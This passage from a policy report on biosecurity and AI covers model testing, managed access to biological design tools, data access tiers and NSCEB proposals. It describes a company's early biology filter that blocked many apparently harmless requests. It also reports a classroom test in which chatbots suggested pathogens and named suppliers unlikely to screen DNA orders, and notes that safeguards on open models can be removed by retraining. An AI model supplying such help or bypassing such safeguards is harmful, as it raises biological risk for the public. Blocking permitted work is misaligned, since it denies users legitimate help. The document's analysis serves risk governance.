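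In the same response, the Center also proposed that an IRE with experts in both AI and biosecurity could work with the funding agency to assess some models before development, as they do for risky experiments. It noted that this would work only if the policy also covered researchers without federal funding. Government evaluation would then be a second check for models that passed this review.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the reporting duty. Two months later, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) wrote to the new administration in noticeably different language in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*. They agreed that the government should avoid excessive regulation and presented biosecurity tests as good for American business. They asked the administration to direct AISI "or its equivalent" to develop test methods first and standards afterwards,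 and suggested that the institute might certify outside evaluators. They also wanted the administration to extend guidance under the 2024 DURC policy to public and private in silico research.

Their commercial argument was weaker than their security argument. They noted that the American companies that screen DNA orders were also market leaders, but large companies can more easily afford to screen, so this does not show that screening made them successful. Their claim that AI companies wanted the government to tell them which biological risks to test for was stronger. They also suggested that the administration work with Congress to give AISI a permanent basis in law, for example by reviving the Future of AI Innovation Act. By their account, the bill authorized between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, which is little money for evaluating hundreds of models.

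The most specific request about legal authority came in December 2025, when Jassi Pannu of the Center testified to a House subcommittee. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly AISI) to define which few biological models pose risks to society. CAISI would reassess its list of capabilities at least every six months. Pannu also asked Congress to give CAISI the authority and resources to develop evaluations for use before development and before release, with results linked to standards for reducing the risk.

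| Date | Proposal | Who would develop or run the tests | What would bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pannu and colleagues | NIST writes tests and guidelines | NIST's guidance alone could not |
| July 2024 | Pannu and colleagues | Governments and developers agree on standard tests | Left open; a government risk-benefit assessment is one option |
| August 2024 | Bloomfield and colleagues | Governments with outside experts; a federal agency works with AISI | Legislation and mandatory rules |
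| December 2024 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | AISI builds the tests; outside evaluators run many of them | Possibly regulation or funders' conditions |
| March 2025 | Hopkins and colleagues | AISI or a successor, with certified outside evaluators | Standards, once reliable methods exist |
| May 2025 | Pannu and colleagues | Governments and developers | International "standards and requirements", not specified further |
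| December 2025 | Pannu | CAISI | Authority from Congress, with standards tied to the results |

Pannu's testimony, which gave a personal opinion and not the Center's, left enforcement unresolved. A body with authority to define risky models and develop tests for them would not necessarily have authority to make a company submit a model or to stop its release. The testimony says that some future models may warrant requirements such as keeping their weights private, but doesn't name the body that would enforce them. The 2024 article in *Science* proposed going further.

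### Is there a risk to test for?

In *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported early evidence from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training had an hour to see whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, outlined how to make them from synthetic DNA and named companies unlikely to screen orders. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine and involved no laboratory work, so it did not show that the chatbots made an attack more likely.

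Two controlled studies soon followed, one by the research organization RAND and the other by OpenAI. Participants planned attacks or answered related questions, either with an LLM from 2023 or with the internet alone. Pannu and colleagues reported in July 2024 that neither study found a statistically significant improvement with the LLM. Experts with GPT-4 were somewhat more accurate on all five of OpenAI's measures, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Pannu and colleagues cautioned against treating either result as a guide to later models.

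Later models improved quickly. In December 2025, Pannu told Congress that some LLMs outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about practical know-how that textbooks leave out. On another benchmark, ABC-Bench, the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and managing laboratory robots, and some of their code ran in a real laboratory. These results undermine the claim that a chatbot offers only what a search engine does, but they do not establish what a novice could accomplish with a chatbot.

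Two trials published in early 2026 address that question more directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without LLMs. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the LLM group and 6.6 percent of the group using the internet without LLMs, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later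 analysis of the pooled results estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

The two results are compatible because an LLM can supply an answer, but someone still has to keep cells alive and notice when a procedure has gone wrong. Sceptics have long argued this. Axios quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, as saying "producing biological weapons is very complex, very complicated". The virologists Walsh and Gronvall interviewed were also more doubtful that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans than they were about biology-specific tools.

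The laboratory trial is the sceptics' best evidence, but so few people in either group finished that it could not have detected a modest effect on completion. Its estimated range for the effect on individual tasks includes a large effect. The trial also tested novices rather than trained biologists who lack one particular skill. It used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

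Developers have become less confident that their models are harmless. In March 2025, Hopkins and colleagues wrote that no available frontier model had capabilities that could lead to high-consequence biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for similar reasons. A failure to rule out risk reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's capabilities, and the companies choose the tests themselves. Pannu noted that no federal law requires them to report the results to CAISI.

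All of this concerns LLMs. There is less evidence about the specialized biological models that the Johns Hopkins proposals mainly address. Bloomfield and colleagues conceded in 2024 that existing models probably did not "substantially contribute" to biological risk. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar view in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. They found that AI tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but that no tool could design a new virus from scratch and no suitable data existed to train one. Any design would also still have to go through the slow process of building and testing in the laboratory. *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes the National Academies as judging AI's contribution by the complexity of the biology, the data available and this laboratory bottleneck.

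Part of that assessment was soon outdated. By September 2025, researchers had used genomic models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. This shows that AI can design a whole working virus, which Carter and colleagues had treated as an open question two years earlier. It is not evidence that a model could design a human pandemic virus, because bacteriophages are small and well studied, and they don't infect people.

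Given this uncertainty, Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that the government should understand what biological models can do before it regulates them. That is a reasonable objection to restricting models now but a poor one to testing them, because testing is how anyone would find out what the models can do. Pannu and colleagues similarly say that it would be "extremely informative" to learn that most biological models can't meaningfully achieve any capability of concern. In May 2025 they knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. That December, Pannu told Congress that CAISI was working with companies to test LLMs for biological threats, but that biological models had "not received the same treatment".

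## Who should have access to biological AI models and their training data?

After testing a model, its developer still has to decide who should be able to use it. If the model has both a dangerous ability and a legitimate use, the developer can publish it, keep it private or, as NTI has urged since 2023, let some people use it on certain conditions. The same choice arises for the data used to train future models.

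### NTI's 2023 recommendations

Carter and colleagues made six recommendations in October 2023. They proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum" where developers, biosecurity experts and officials would work out safeguards for models. They also asked governments to make policy much faster, for example by shortening rule-making procedures, and to give experimental policies expiry dates in case they failed. Developers were to adopt the model safeguards that were ready for use and study those that were not. The other two recommendations covered checks before a digital design becomes a physical organism, mainly DNA screening, and AI tools for pandemic preparedness.

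They considered four safeguards ready: evaluating a model before release, giving users a way to report hazardous output, limiting harmful output by technical means, and controlling access. Developers usually control access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive the results without getting a copy of the model.

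Yet Carter and colleagues also listed access to biodesign tools for further study, along with access to computing power and data. They included the tools because companies already offered many of their larger LLMs through APIs, whereas academics often gave their design tools away. They did not yet know which design tools to restrict, how to verify that a user was legitimate, or how much the restrictions would hinder useful research.

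Many of their interviewees were pessimistic about controlling computing power. A developer can train many design tools on modest equipment, and people had already found ways to adapt large language models on a laptop. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (draft, May 2024) still included the idea, but NTI's later papers concentrate on access to models and data.

NTI set up the forum itself. It first met in 2024, with more than 25 participants, according to NTI's project web page, *AIxBio Global Forum* ("AIxBio" means AI combined with biology). Members include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and the Indian Institute of Science. One working group covers biological design tools, and another covers risk assessment, evaluations and new developments.

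In 2025, more than 35 experts signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which came out of the forum. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins. The signatories warned that someone might be able to use AI to design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature, possibly within a few years. They called for governance mechanisms and technical guardrails but did not say which ones. This general wording probably helped people from so many countries and professions agree to sign. NTI worked out the details of access in its own papers.

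### Why built-in safeguards depend on access

For *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) discussed with more than 20 experts the protections that developers can build into a design tool. A developer can leave pathogen data out of the training set, or train the model to return nothing useful when a request looks risky. Software can compare each finished design with a database of dangerous sequences and block or flag a match. The tool can also attach a signed record of how the user made the design, which a DNA seller could check before filling an order. According to NTI's Yassif, the organization had developed a standard for such records and a screening method for design tools by early 2026.

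Anyone who holds the complete model can undo these protections. The screening step or the signed record may be a few lines of code, which a user can delete. Restoring an ability the developer left out takes further training, as with Evo. The 2024 paper therefore treats managed access as necessary for the other safeguards to work.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, distinguish a model's code, its training data and its weights (the numbers set during training). The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. A user with the code and weights can run the model, change it and pass it on, while a competent user with the code and training data can train an equivalent model. A developer who withholds only the weights is therefore relying on the cost of training as a barrier, and that cost may be low for a small protein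 model.

Researchers are trying to protect open models by making a tool's design function depend on its safeguards, so that removing the safeguards would break the design function. In 2024 Carter and colleagues thought this might be feasible but would need more research and testing. The approach would stop unskilled users more reliably than experts.

Filters have limits even when the model stays on the developer's server. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters and output screening suit biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. A filter that looks for similarity to known toxins may miss a protein that has the same effect but a different sequence. The paper proposes relying more on checks of the user, through a three-tier system inspired by the "know your customer" rules that banks follow against money laundering.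 This avoids having to predict biological function, but a qualified scientist with bad intentions could pass the check. Monitoring that person's use of the model would be the only likely way to detect the problem.

### How managed access would work

In their January 2026 framework, Carter and Butchello combine checks on users with monitoring and answer many of the questions that NTI had left for further study in 2023. They interviewed people who had run or considered access controls for six tools and datasets, then consulted 15 more experts and held a workshop on a draft.

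The developer begins by rating the tool's risk on a scale of one to four. Carter and Butchello list ways in which someone might misuse eight types of tool, drawing on an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. A protein engineering tool might help someone make a toxin more harmful, for example. Three further features can raise the rating:

- The developer trained or tested the model with new experimental data, especially on pathogens.
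- The model can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature.
- The model works across a wide range of organisms.

A full assessment would also consider who might misuse the tool and whether they would succeed. Few academic developers know enough about bioweapons to judge that, so the framework gives them a rough guide with an example for each level.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
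|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
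| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

For models rated level 2 or higher, API users face the same checks as people who want a full model rated one level lower. The developer can be less strict with API users because it keeps control of the model.

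Suppose a laboratory has built the level 3 tool, which helps gene therapies get past the patient's immune system. A scientist who wants to use it through an API would give an email address or phone number and show some affiliation with a relevant institution or group. An institutional email address would usually be enough, but the laboratory could also accept a reasonable explanation from someone without one.

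A scientist who wants the full model would face closer checks. The laboratory might hold a video call or ask for government identification, then look for publications, conference appearances or other signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. For a level 4 tool, it would also verify the project through grant documents or a colleague who knows the plans. When an order resembles part of a pathogen, DNA sellers often go further and ask the institution's biosafety officer to sign. Lighter checks for a design tool are defensible because it supplies information rather than physical material.

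The laboratory can then deliver the tool through an API, which keeps the built-in safeguards in place and can let users train the model further on their own data without seeing the weights. If the laboratory hands over the full model, it has to rely mainly on a license. The license would let recipients share the model with other legitimate users at level 2 but forbid sharing at levels 3 and 4. A license cannot physically stop recipients from copying the model, so Carter and Butchello also suggest secure computing environments from which users cannot download the weights.

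The laboratory logs API requests and reviews anything unusual. It may flag a user based on the number and pattern of their requests alone, or because they used a general-purpose tool to request a design related to a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory could then contact the user, ask for more evidence of identity or refuse to provide the output. A few participants in the project wanted a link to law enforcement in serious cases.

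Monitoring is the least developed part of the scheme. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods need investment before they can catch real risks without obstructing useful work. Attempts at misuse are presumably rare, so it would be hard to learn from experience whether the monitoring works. The framework is voluntary, and developers would rate their own tools, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. Carter and Butchello want governments and funders to add incentives later, once there are platforms and agreed practices to build on.

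### Open science, cost and exclusion

Many scientists object to any restriction on research software. They expect to examine a published tool, reproduce its results and build on it, and many journals and funders require open release for these reasons. *Nature* and Google DeepMind faced a backlash when the journal published the paper on AlphaFold 3, a protein structure model, without requiring the company to release the source code. DeepMind had provided a free web server for noncommercial research, and after the criticism it promised to also release the weights and the code needed to run the model.

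NTI's papers suggest that a hosting platform could give peer reviewers the full model while other users worked through an API, and that a detailed written method might sometimes replace the source code. Biologists already accept conditions on some shared resources. Researchers who want human genome data usually have to meet strict criteria, and users of GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, are asked to register with an institutional email address. Some of the protein designers interviewed in 2024 also preferred to keep a tool closed until they had finished their laboratory work or secured a patent.

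The objection is weaker for the most dangerous tools, because only a few researchers need them. It is stronger at level 2, which covers broad biological models that nobody has validated in the laboratory, because many groups want to adapt these models for purposes the original developers never considered. Registration is a light burden, but the license would also require each group to check anyone with whom it shares its version.

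Cost is a more practical obstacle to managed access. A team that publishes its model online has little more to pay, but a team that offers an API must provide computing power for every use. Academic grants rarely cover this after a project ends, and staff move on, so open release is often the best way to keep a tool available. In Carter and Butchello's case studies, smaller organizations also mentioned the legal cost of licenses and the time needed to verify users. US national laboratories were confident they had the computers, lawyers and staff to manage access.

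NTI wants funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms where needed. One platform could verify users for many tools, so small teams would not have to do it themselves. It would still be expensive to run, and foreign scientists might be reluctant to use it if the US government ran it. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

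The experts NTI consulted in 2023 also warned that restrictions could fall hardest on researchers in poorer countries. The usual signs of legitimacy, such as a known university or a list of publications, favor people at established institutions. But open weights are of little use to someone who lacks the computers or programming skills to run the model, and a free API might give that person more access. Galaxy, a web service that lets biologists analyze data by pointing and clicking, provides similar access to other research software.

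This reply depends on free or cheap access and on sensible decisions about unfamiliar applicants. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to make those decisions. That would help a good applicant with an unusual background but also leave room for prejudice. The framework recommends transparent, consistently applied criteria, while acknowledging that decisions will ultimately depend on good-faith judgment.

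The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, must decide who can use its planned "Pandemic Preparedness Engine", an AI system that would combine data and tools from many sources. CEPI wants to define in advance objective criteria for each level of access, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get what they need. It discussed the issue at a workshop with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa in Nairobi in March 2026.

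Some protein designers have preferred to set their own rules. In 2024 they published a statement of values and commitments for the responsible development of AI in their field, and many people signed it. Carter and colleagues welcomed it that year as a way to build awareness and norms but noted that it still lacked details on implementation. A workshop in January 2025 developed the commitments further. Its report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommends improving how DNA screening handles AI-generated designs and assessing the risks and benefits of design tools.

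Commitments of this kind require few resources and come from the people who understand the tools best. But they bind only those who sign them, and anyone can download an open model without signing. Few of the models in the analysis cited by Hanke and colleagues had any safeguards, which suggests that good intentions have not yet changed much in practice. That count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most biological models pose little risk and may not need safeguards.

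### Managed access at companies

Companies have adopted managed access more readily than universities, partly because they want to protect their products. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review of safeguards for protein design, notes that some companies offer their models through interfaces that let them control and monitor use. By early 2026, according to Carter and Butchello, anyone could use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation could download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and released a smaller version openly for academic research.

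In one case, biosecurity was the main reason for restricting access. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to get them past DNA screening. Some of the resulting data and software could help someone evade screening, so Microsoft and IBBIS published the study in *Science* but set up tiered access to the sensitive material.

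Anthropic applies a similar approach to LLMs. Its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models come in pairs with the same weights but different safeguards. The general public can use Fable, which blocks or limits some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is only for vetted organizations. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to let selected researchers use Fable without its biology and chemistry safeguards.

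At first, a very broad filter applied to everyone else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. The company later rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and described harmless uses in detail. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, the change cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent. Many of the requests the first filter stopped were presumably harmless, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

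Anthropic widened specialists' access to Mythos in stages. R&D World reported that, at the time of Fable 5.1, Anthropic invited selected US organizations to use Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program it had developed with the US government. Life scientists have been able to apply since Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some customers will not want to leave confidential research on someone else's servers, so Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor records in the customer's own storage.

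Anthropic's approach is close to NTI's sequence of rating the model, verifying the user, serving the model remotely and reviewing what happens. This sequence is easier for Anthropic to follow than for a university laboratory because the company already hosts its models, charges for their use and employs people to monitor them. Anthropic also decides which scientists qualify, though the government has sometimes influenced who gets access. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations only after the government had approved the move and lifted export controls.

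The program also matters for biological design, which NTI originally associated with specialized tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. An access policy limited to specialized biological models would now not cover some of the systems that can do this work.

### Access to training data

Controls on data would apply before anyone trains a model. NTI was doubtful about them in 2023. A few of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed wanted to restrict data such as pathogen genomes or company records on toxic proteins, but many thought such restrictions would not work. Much of the information was already public, with copies in many places. Pathogens also account for a disproportionate share of the DNA and protein sequences in public databases, so removing them could weaken models that have nothing to do with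 disease. Carter and colleagues concluded that taking public pathogen genomes off the internet might be impossible, and that trying could do more harm than good by hindering research and disease surveillance. They saw more promise in managing access to databases that were still private.

A year later, in 2024, NTI paid more attention to future datasets. Carter and colleagues expected demand from AI developers to produce much larger and better biological datasets, and recommended a written framework for access to them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that the underlying rules of the biology are often unknown, so models have to find patterns in large amounts of data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of that report, points out that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.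 Whoever produces new ones could therefore have considerable influence over what models learn to do.

The most detailed plan for using that influence is a system of "Biosecurity Data Levels" (BDLs). Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), including Pannu, Inglesby and Cicero of Johns Hopkins, proposed it in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026. In Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), *Scaling Laws*, Pannu and Bloomfield traced the idea to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists had agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI.

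A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the five levels, which classify data by what a model could learn from them. Their names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unconnected. Each level generally keeps the technical controls of the one below it and adds more.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data | Examples of added controls |
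|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, from their genomes or protein structures | Users under managed access | Access logs, limits on downloads, alerts for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaked data |
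| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or drug and vaccine resistance in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with an approved purpose | Work only inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants more transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance | Facial recognition, full records of where data came from |

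In the secure environments required for the top two levels, researchers can run code on the data but cannot download it. Staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a British service, already works this way with health records. For AI, the environment would also have to stop people from exporting the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, since much of what the model learned might be recoverable from them. Training large models also takes far more computing power than most health research, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

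The higher levels cover mainly functional data, which link a virus's sequence to what the virus does. It is hard to predict from a genome alone how easily a virus spreads, because many processes in cells and whole organisms lie between the two. A dataset that pairs thousands of variants with their measured effects gives a model much more direct information. Some evidence suggests that viral data in general also matter. When several of the authors trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, which its developers had left out of the training data, it became better at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity.

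That experiment used sequences, however, so it supports controlling the lower levels more directly than it supports special treatment of functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn most of what they need from sequences, the system will place its strictest controls on the wrong data and will have to be revised. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for experiments that add or remove particular datasets to test this.

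The proposed controls would apply only to newly created data. This largely avoids NTI's 2023 objection, since nobody would have to withdraw genomes that are already public. Existing data would also stay available, including the viral sequences that people have used to retrain Evo. The controls would be most useful for properties that scientists have not yet measured on a large scale.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would classify the project with a simple tool, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying cases itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike DURC policy, the rules would apply to everyone, with or without federal funding.

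This would keep a role for local committees but give them much less discretion. The authors criticize DURC policy for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, because people will answer differently. Yet their own definitions use the same test, since each level above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to replace that test with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, a committee would face much the same uncertainty as an IRE does now.

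An outbreak would be the hardest test of data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers the first weeks of the pandemic. Under the published definitions, the genome of a new coronavirus would belong in BDL-1 or above, and measurements of how its mutations affect antibodies could reach BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone would first have to recognize the outbreak as significant, which could delay access in the early days, when researchers need the data most urgently. Data released under the exemption would also remain public, so developers could still train models on them after the emergency ended.

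Data controls could make it easier to leave models open. If a malicious user cannot get the data needed to restore a missing ability, publishing a model's weights is less dangerous, and developers might not need such elaborate safeguards. Data controls may also have an economic benefit. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) proposes managed access mainly because American biological data are scattered across systems that do not work together. Judd presents a common framework as a way to support innovation as well as national security.

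None of this would work for long in one country alone, because a dataset published openly abroad is just as useful to an American developer as one published at home. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that every country with significant biological research would eventually have to adopt similar rules.

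## What did the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommend?

The Johns Hopkins researchers hoped that other countries would adopt similar rules, but NSCEB was more concerned that China would overtake the United States in biotechnology. Its advice on AI models was a small part of its response to that concern.

Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), the commission had to consider how the United States could "advance and secure" biotechnology for national security and defense. Four of the commissioners, including the chair, Senator Todd Young, are members of Congress, with two from each party. The others come from industry, universities, the military and intelligence.

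The commission's three main texts on the subject differ in status. McKenzie (2024), in *New Biotech Commission Issues Interim Report*, wrote that the December 2023 report contained "initial policy recommendations". In that report, NSCEB (2023) planned to prepare the government for advances in biology, speed up innovation, and protect against misuse. NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, a two-page staff white paper, followed a month later. The commissioners contributed to it, but according to a note in the paper, it contains ideas they were still considering. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the final report, contains 49 recommendations that the commissioners approved unanimously.

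### The staff's options

Seven of the white paper's 11 options were meant to promote innovation. The staff suggested a central office for biological data, a computing cluster for AI and biotechnology, and a research program that would supply models and data. They also suggested a network of "cloud labs", automated laboratories that scientists operate remotely. The other three were a consortium of government, industry and universities, a working group with close intelligence allies, and a Defense Department "sandbox" for pilot projects.

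Two options concerned oversight of models. In one, Congress would authorize NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, to set up and oversee an independent group to assess the risks of biological AI models. Its experts, drawn from universities and industry, would adapt each assessment to the type of model and the biological risk. The staff wanted the assessments to be quick and consistent to avoid stifling innovation. The staff did not specify whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen to a model that the group considered dangerous.

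Under the other proposal, federal agencies would bring AI developers and scientific journals together to write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models. The same group could also recommend guardrails for models that are already public.

The last two options concerned future risk. Every year, intelligence agencies would assess threats from AI and biotechnology and possible countermeasures in an unclassified document that might have a classified annex. The staff expected these assessments to provide reasons for changing oversight. A new office would compare American biotechnology with that of rival countries.

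### The joint reply

In April 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI, the Federation of American Scientists, and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University responded jointly in *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Pannu et al., 2024). They supported nearly everything the commission's staff had suggested but attached conditions to most of it.

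The four organizations wanted the commission to define the independent group's job before anyone chose its members. The group would identify the most serious risks, decide which models to examine, and work out how to keep pandemic risks from becoming open source or turning into physical organisms. Most tools would get a rapid assessment, but tools that made it cheaper, faster or easier to build a pandemic pathogen from scratch, or to enhance one, would be assessed more rigorously. The organizations prioritized the same two classes of pandemic risk that the Johns Hopkins researchers had raised with NIST that February.

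The groups agreed that a network of cloud labs would help researchers who lack equipment or skilled staff. But such labs also reduce the skill needed to run an experiment, and their operators have few ways to check what a mailed sample contains. The groups therefore wanted rules for verifying samples, checking customers and logging experiments to be set before the network opened, or at least alongside it.

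Automated labs might also produce large new datasets on how viruses spread or evade immunity. The groups supported making biological data easier to use but wanted controlled access to this kind of data. They took this position almost two years before several of their colleagues published the Biosecurity Data Levels.

They proposed making access to the computing cluster and the research program conditional on safety rules for the projects, people, settings, data and outputs involved. They thought the consortium should focus on sharing information about severe risks, a need the Johns Hopkins Center had identified at a November 2023 meeting with AI companies and officials. They supported the defense sandbox with almost no conditions. They also supported the annual intelligence assessments, but pointed out that neither assessing a risk nor sharing intelligence about it with allies reduces it.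 They wanted the United States to join a wider international forum of the kind NTI had proposed.

The groups also asked for four measures the staff had left out: mandatory model evaluations with government audits, compulsory screening of DNA orders, ways to manage access to the riskiest biological design tools, and more training and visas for specialists. They noted a shortage of people able to red-team models for biological threats.

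### Should competition set the level of oversight?

The most basic disagreement was over the purpose of the comparison with rival countries. The staff wanted it so that the government could "calibrate AIxBio oversight policies to prevent ceding any competitive advantage". The four groups agreed that such a comparison would be useful but rejected this purpose. They replied that oversight should mainly protect the public from the most severe risks, above all pandemics.

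The commission worries about competition for national security reasons as well as commercial ones. At an industry convention in June 2025, two commissioners argued that a threat to American leadership in biotechnology is a threat to national security, according to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025). The final report gives several reasons for this view. The State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programs, and that China is doing dual-use research that may violate the treaty against such weapons. A country that leads in biotechnology can detect an attack sooner, develop vaccines faster, and have more influence over how others use the technology. A country that depends on a rival for medicines could lose access to them in a conflict.

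As evidence that the American lead is slipping, NSCEB points to the most highly cited papers in synthetic biology. In 2010, American researchers published 45 percent of them and Chinese researchers 13 percent. By 2023, the American share was 7 percent and the Chinese share 60 percent. Citations are a rough measure of leadership, though. In its July newsletter, NSCEB (2026) mentioned a survey, reported by Reuters, in which respondents still put the United States ahead overall but saw China as the clear leader in two of six sectors.

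The groups replied, in part, that the two aims conflict less than the staff feared. They argued that if oversight focuses on a few pandemic-level risks, the "vast majority" of work on AI and biotechnology can go ahead without it. They also said that one sign of a successful policy is that it leaves room for a strong biotechnology industry.

American leadership in biotechnology helps most against a hostile state that develops its own weapons. It protects much less against misuse of an American model that anyone can download, or against an accident in an American laboratory. A pandemic that began in either way would reach the United States whichever country led. Judging oversight by its effect on competition would also tend to weaken it, since evidence that China was catching up would be a reason to relax American rules, whether or not the models had become safer.

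The commission's argument is stronger for rules that achieve little. If American developers face restrictions while an equally capable model is available from abroad, the restrictions impose a burden and protect almost nobody. Comparing the United States with other countries would help identify such cases. This supports using the comparison to choose between safeguards, which the four groups could accept, but not to decide how much risk the public should bear.

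Unlike the white paper, the final report argues that weak oversight can itself slow innovation, because scientists and officials resort to a moratorium when research gets ahead of the rules. One of its principles is to work with other countries on biosafety and biosecurity, "including China where prudent". Competition still limits what people consider possible. When the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together experts and officials, including some from NSCEB, they discussed which ways of reducing risk remained feasible given the rivalry with China.

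### Is publication too late?

The four groups agreed with the staff that developers and journals need guidance on publishing harmful algorithms. But they predicted that a policy focused mainly on publication would be "a failed strategy". Publication is the last step in developing a technology, and by then researchers have already shared the dangerous information with collaborators and stored it on many devices, often without security protocols. Journals also don't want to decide what is too hazardous to print, and have often asked the government to make that decision earlier.

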